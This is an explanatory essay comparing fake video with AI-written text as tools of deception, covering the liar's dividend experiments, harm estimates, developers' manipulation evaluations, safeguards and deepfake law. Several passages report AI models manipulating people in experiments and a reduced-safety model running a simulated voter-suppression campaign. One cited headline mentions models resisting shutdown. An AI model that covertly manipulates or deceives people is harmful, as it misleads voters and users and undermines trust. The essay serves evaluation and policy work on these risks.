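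Researchers can't ethically assign people to become victims, but they could survey existing victims about distress, lost work and withdrawal from public life, and compare those targeted with fake images with those targeted in writing. They would have to account for differences between attackers who choose different methods, because someone willing to make a deepfake may also harass the victim in other ways.

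General crime statistics are a poor guide to how many people this happens to. Extortion was among the complaints Americans most often reported to the FBI in 2025, according to HSToday, but that category isn't limited to sexual images, let alone fake ones. It also leaves out people whose images someone shared without asking for money.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can help guilty people deny genuine evidence. If a genuine recording shows Holt promising the hospital to her donors, she can say that AI produced it. Chesney and Citron warned of this effect, which they called the liar's dividend. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that such denials worry him more than people falling for fakes.

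People do dismiss real footage as deepfakes. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the false claim that real media was a deepfake. The study shows that people make this claim, but not that anyone believes it.

*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) builds on experiments by Schiff and colleagues that tested whether a false denial works. Americans in those experiments learned about genuine scandals in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, either by watching the video or by reading a transcript. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake, while others saw no response. In the statement, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more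 or accused opponents of a smear.

In February 2021, blaming opponents and talking generally about uncertainty each raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.19 SD among people who had read about the scandal. The share of readers who rejected the politician fell from 44% to about a third. Neither denial detectably raised support among people who had watched a video of the scandal. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the gains among readers were slightly larger. Blaming opponents also raised support among video viewers, by 0.14 SD, but talking generally about uncertainty still didn't.

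The original finding, that dismissing evidence as fake works against text but not against video, therefore held up only partly when it was tested again within two years. By then, the share of people who hadn't heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the second experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, which could explain why attacking opponents worked better.

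The wording may also partly explain the difference between text and video. A politician responding to a transcript only had to deny the story, while one responding to a video had to make the more elaborate accusation that someone had made a deepfake. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to trust what they have seen before.

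Another experiment in the series raises doubts about how much of the dividend is new. When the politician called a written story fake, support was 0.10 SD higher than after an apology. When the politician denied the story without mentioning misinformation, support was only about 0.04 SD higher than after the apology, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.06 SD gap between the two denials could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that calling a story fake works better than simply denying it, as politicians did long before deepfakes existed.

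Grohmann and colleagues tested video again in early 2024, with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01), a difference of almost one standard deviation.

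The apology probably caused much of the gap in ratings. It confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the ratings rather than the lie raising them. The experiment can't separate these effects because nobody saw the video without a response. The researchers' analysis supports this explanation, attributing only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point gap to people's suspicion that the video was manipulated.

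However, people who read the false deepfake claim were about one point more inclined, again on a seven-point scale, to think someone had tampered with the footage. For one politician, this moved the average from leaning towards "real" to undecided, and for the other from undecided to leaning towards "fake". The German participants didn't know either politician, and slurred speech is easy to fake, as the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi showed, so a clear recording of a familiar politician might be harder to deny.

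This experiment had no text version, so it can't show whether denials still work better against written reports. It does show that denials can work even against real video. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar effect when they put a false deepfake warning on a genuine confession.

All the experiments by Schiff and by Grohmann and their colleagues predate the generators that now produce clips most people can't tell from real footage. If viewers treat video as weaker evidence once anyone can fake it, video's advantage over text as evidence against a politician who falsely denies a scandal should have shrunk further since 2024. Repeating the 2021 experiment with the same scandals, in both formats, and with equally worded denials would test this prediction.

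For now, a liar probably still gains more by denying a written report than by denying a video. But fake video makes denying a real video more plausible than fake text does. People have always been able to invent quotations, so better AI writing gives Holt little new basis for denying a genuine recording of her voice and face.

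## Which evaluations and safeguards deserve priority

Companies and regulators can't test every misuse of AI at once. Because the danger of each medium varies so much with its use, it makes sense to estimate the harm from each use separately and then add the estimates up:

expected harm = sum over uses of (people reached × change per person × harm per change)

"Change per person" is the average chance that a message makes someone do or believe something they otherwise wouldn't. "Harm per change" is how much harm each such change causes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

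| Use | People reached | Change per person | Harm per change | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news video saying a polling place has moved | 20,000 | 1.2% | 1 lost vote | 240 votes |
| Text messages with the same claim | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1 lost vote | 500 votes |
| Deepfake video advertising a worthless investment | 100,000 | 0.02% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Written AI conversations selling the same investment | 1,000 | 4% | $5,000 | $200,000 |

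In the polling-place hoax, the video is a fifth more effective per person, but the text messages stop about twice as many people from voting because they reach more people. The video would have to reach about 42,000 people to stop as many. In the investment scam, the chatbot talks to one person for every hundred who see the video, but a person who talks to the chatbot is 200 times as likely to pay as one who sees the video.

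These totals aren't enough to decide which tool to restrict, because a forger who loses one tool will try another. If the forger couldn't make the video and texted the same 20,000 people instead, 200 would still fail to vote, so restricting the video tool would save 40 votes rather than 240. Tools can also depend on each other. If the scammer finds those 1,000 chat partners through the video advertisement, blocking either the advertisement or the chats prevents most of the fraud.

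Evaluators should count the people depicted in fake intimate images rather than the viewers. Harm to a few victims could matter more than a smear that barely affects the people of a city.

In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a short video. A video would therefore have the larger total effect if it reached more than about 1.5 times as many people as the chatbots did. In an election it probably would, since few people discuss politics with chatbots.

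### What developers test now

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list manipulation as a risk, but they treat it quite differently.

| Developer | Status of manipulation | Approach | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped from its main framework in 2025, later listed in a compliance framework | Mostly monitoring after release | Text and voice in its 2024 tests |
| Google DeepMind | Added in September 2025 | Experiments with people | Conversation, with other media to follow |
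| Anthropic | In its compliance framework since December 2025 | Simulated influence campaigns | Text |

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its plan for tracking dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three categories and leaves persuasion out. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company hadn't even kept persuasion as a subject for further research.

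OpenAI has since started listing persuasion as a risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation". It is one of four systemic risks in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework has capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

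Monitoring finds real cases of misuse, and laboratory tests can't measure how many people an influence operation will reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations, scams and a network of fake dating apps that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun, and an account's chat history rarely shows whether the target changed their mind. A company also can't use monitoring to find out before release whether adding a voice will make its model more persuasive.

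OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most harms from fake media are much smaller and more numerous. All the AI-linked fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 came to about $893 million, across more than 22,000 complaints. A company that looked only for single large incidents would miss this fraud.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A company representative described new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the category is still "exploratory". A model reaches the critical level if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course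 of interactions with the model" and severe harm can reasonably be expected. That definition fits a chatbot well but a video generator poorly, because the people its clips deceive may never use the model themselves.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers randomly assigned participants to no AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model without that instruction. They measured both attitudes and behaviour, such as simulated investment decisions. The AI was least effective on health, and its success in one area didn't predict its success in another, which is a good reason to test each use separately.

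King says the team will next study audio, video and image "inputs". If "inputs" means only what users show the model, the research still won't cover fakes that a model makes.

Anthropic assesses manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The thresholds in its voluntary safety policy don't cover manipulation. The framework has two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run an entire deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with its targets, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

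Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the test. The model gets simulated social media platforms and must run a weeks-long campaign, either to discourage a candidate's voters or to inflame social divisions. Some of its accounts are banned and its posting is limited to test whether the model adapts. A version with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first task and 28.5 on the second, compared with 23.5 and 26 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The fully trained version refused both tasks.

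Those scores were in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model had nearly reached the top of the scale, and Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next version's system card, also has a section on influence campaigns, so Anthropic evidently still assesses this.

Google's experiments measure change per person, while Anthropic's simulation is closer to measuring how large a campaign a model could run. A developer needs both measures to estimate harm. Neither compares a fake video with the same falsehood in text.

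A text model can also contribute to a fake recording, because a criminal with a voice-cloning program still needs a script. In one of Anthropic's election tests, someone asked Claude for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling locations. Claude helped with the scene but wouldn't write the call script, because it would work just as well outside the novel.

### How to compare media fairly

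A fair test would give every group the same false claim about a fictional official, with versions made by people who are good at each medium. It needs six groups:

- a transcript of the video;
- the most persuasive article a skilled writer can produce from the same facts;
- the video;
- a written conversation with an AI system;
- a spoken conversation with the same system;
- a control group that gets an unrelated message.

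The two conversations should use the same model and instructions. Researchers should also record how long each person spends in conversation and repeat part of the test with equal time limits, to separate the effect of the medium from the effect of length.

Such a test has to be large. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video's advantage over a transcript in changing agreement was about 0.08 SD for political advertisements. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly:

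people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in SD)²

Detecting an effect of 0.08 SD requires 2,500 people per group, or 15,000 in all. Measuring opinions beforehand cuts this to about 900 per group if people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8.

The researchers should question people again after a month. If a quarter don't respond, each group has to start with 1,200 people. At the second interview, they could ask about the official before reminding anyone of the message, then measure a real choice, such as whether to donate part of a bonus. They would have to tell participants the truth at the end, and telling a random half earlier would show which medium's influence shrinks least after a correction.

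Impersonation needs a different test, because the outcome that matters is whether someone pays. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as training. If staff had consented to such exercises in general, a company could send each finance employee an urgent payment request, choosing at random whether it came by email, by phone in a generic voice, by phone in a clone of their boss's voice, or by video call. It could then count how many tried to pay and how many first checked through another channel, without moving any real money. Unlike the Hong Kong fraud itself, this test would show what deepfakes add in such a case.

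I don't expect developers to run all of this before every release. They should probably start with the impersonation test and the spoken conversation, because existing studies of both are very small and people can already buy the technology.

### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

A cloned voice works in fraud because it seems to prove who is calling, so safeguards should focus on verifying identity. A cloning service can ask the speaker to read a new, randomly chosen sentence aloud and refuse to make the clone unless the voice matches the sample. Someone who has only recordings of Joe Biden would fail that check. But criminals can avoid it by running their own software, so the people they call need protection too. Anna Holt's treasurer can defeat even a perfect clone by always calling back on a number already on file.

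Consent also matters for intimate images, but labeling them as AI-generated doesn't undo the humiliation. Developers can block their generators from making sexual images of real people, and platforms can remove copies quickly. These controls should be a high priority because the harm is severe and blocking such requests prevents hardly any legitimate use.

Provenance data can help people check recordings presented as footage of real events. A camera or an AI generator attaches a signed record of how and when it made the file, and software can check whether anyone has changed the file since. The record could expose last year's flood footage posted as today's, and it could help a journalist defend a genuine recording that Holt calls fake. But a screenshot or re-recording usually loses the data, and much genuine footage never had any, so missing data doesn't prove that a recording is fake.

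Visible labels seem to affect video more than text. FiftyPlusOne describes a study by a foundation linked to American political consultants that put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. Voters trusted the content less and were less receptive to the message. Labels can therefore discredit genuine footage. In experiments with specific deepfake warnings, much of a fake's influence remained.

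*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on text. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes, with a label crediting it to an AI model, a label crediting it to a human expert, or no label. The arguments shifted support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92% of participants said they believed the label. Labels might have more effect in other settings, because the data are from 2024 and the researchers chose less polarising issues and fact-based arguments.

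This difference between video and text makes sense, because knowing that AI made a video removes a reason to think the event happened, while an argument for paying athletes is no weaker if AI wrote it.

Warning people that AI can be used to persuade them may work better than labeling content as AI-generated. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Everyone then talked to a model that was trying to change their mind, about housing in one experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the other. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% on average (margin of error 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the model would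 argue made no detectable further difference.

The protection looks smaller when measured in points. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that change by about 2 points, which suggests a reduction of only a quarter. The 48% figure is higher because it averages the percentage reductions for different topics and styles of persuasion, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The 8.4-point estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the main analysis, but a warning may remove less than half of the effect of a very persuasive chatbot.

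Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point, which could be due to chance. But participants read the warning just before the conversation and answered questions right after it, so it is unclear whether the warning would still work after they had seen it many times. The warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a false belief. And someone using a chatbot to deceive people won't display the warning, so schools, platforms or phone makers would have to provide it.

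Advance warnings are cheap and could cover every medium. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that explaining to people beforehand how AI generates content and makes mistakes lowers the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Chatbot developers can also forbid business customers from giving a model hidden instructions to persuade its users, and check conversations for signs of this. Automatic accuracy checks could catch false claims, which seem to persuade about as well as true ones. But they wouldn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with a one-sided selection of true facts, so the rule against covert persuasion is also needed.

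### What the law covers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets stricter disclosure rules for deepfakes than for AI-written text. Companies that provide AI generators must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must also disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. AI-written text requires disclosure only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

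Chatbots must also tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 doesn't require them to reveal that someone has told them to persuade, although such a disclosure would be closer to the information that helped in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. A separate article bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

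In the United States, 31 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications by April 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by KSL. Most require only a label, and many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, as FiftyPlusOne notes. Some also require intent to harm a candidate, which is hard to prove.

Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that AI ads mocking James Talarico had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June, months before the ban began. One expert told Tuquero that much of the damage would be done before the ban started. That may be too pessimistic, since the damage from the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes had largely faded within a week. But a 30-day ban can't stop an ad from attracting donations or followers in June.

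The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act covers only visual material and defines a digital forgery as an intimate image that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic one. A crude but recognisable fake may therefore fall outside the Act, even though it can also humiliate the victim.

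### The case for putting video first

There is still a good argument for making fake video the first priority, because people can act on it before fact-checkers finish their work. The false footage of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared days after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Tens of thousands of people watched it, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka, and hundreds of AI-made clips about the war circulated on X. In such a crisis, a fake can do harm if people believe for just an hour that something happened, and video's lead over text is much larger for belief than for persuasion. In that hour, someone might flee, retaliate or sell shares.

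Google recommends only moderate security for models with dangerous powers of manipulation, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself. That reasoning is plausible for a chatbot that changes political views over many conversations, but much weaker for a fake video of a missile strike. Most experiments comparing fakes with text used older generators, so they may understate how convincing such a video would be now.

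But text can cause a crisis just as quickly when it seems to come from a trusted source. In April 2013, hackers posted a false, text-only report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes before recovering. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon was followed by a dip of about 0.3%. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that text is worse.

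Restricting video generators also wouldn't stop people from posting real footage of an older war with a new caption. In the first hours of a crisis, platforms could instead slow the spread of any report of an attack or disaster until someone has confirmed it, whether the report is an AI video, old footage or a post from a hacked news account.
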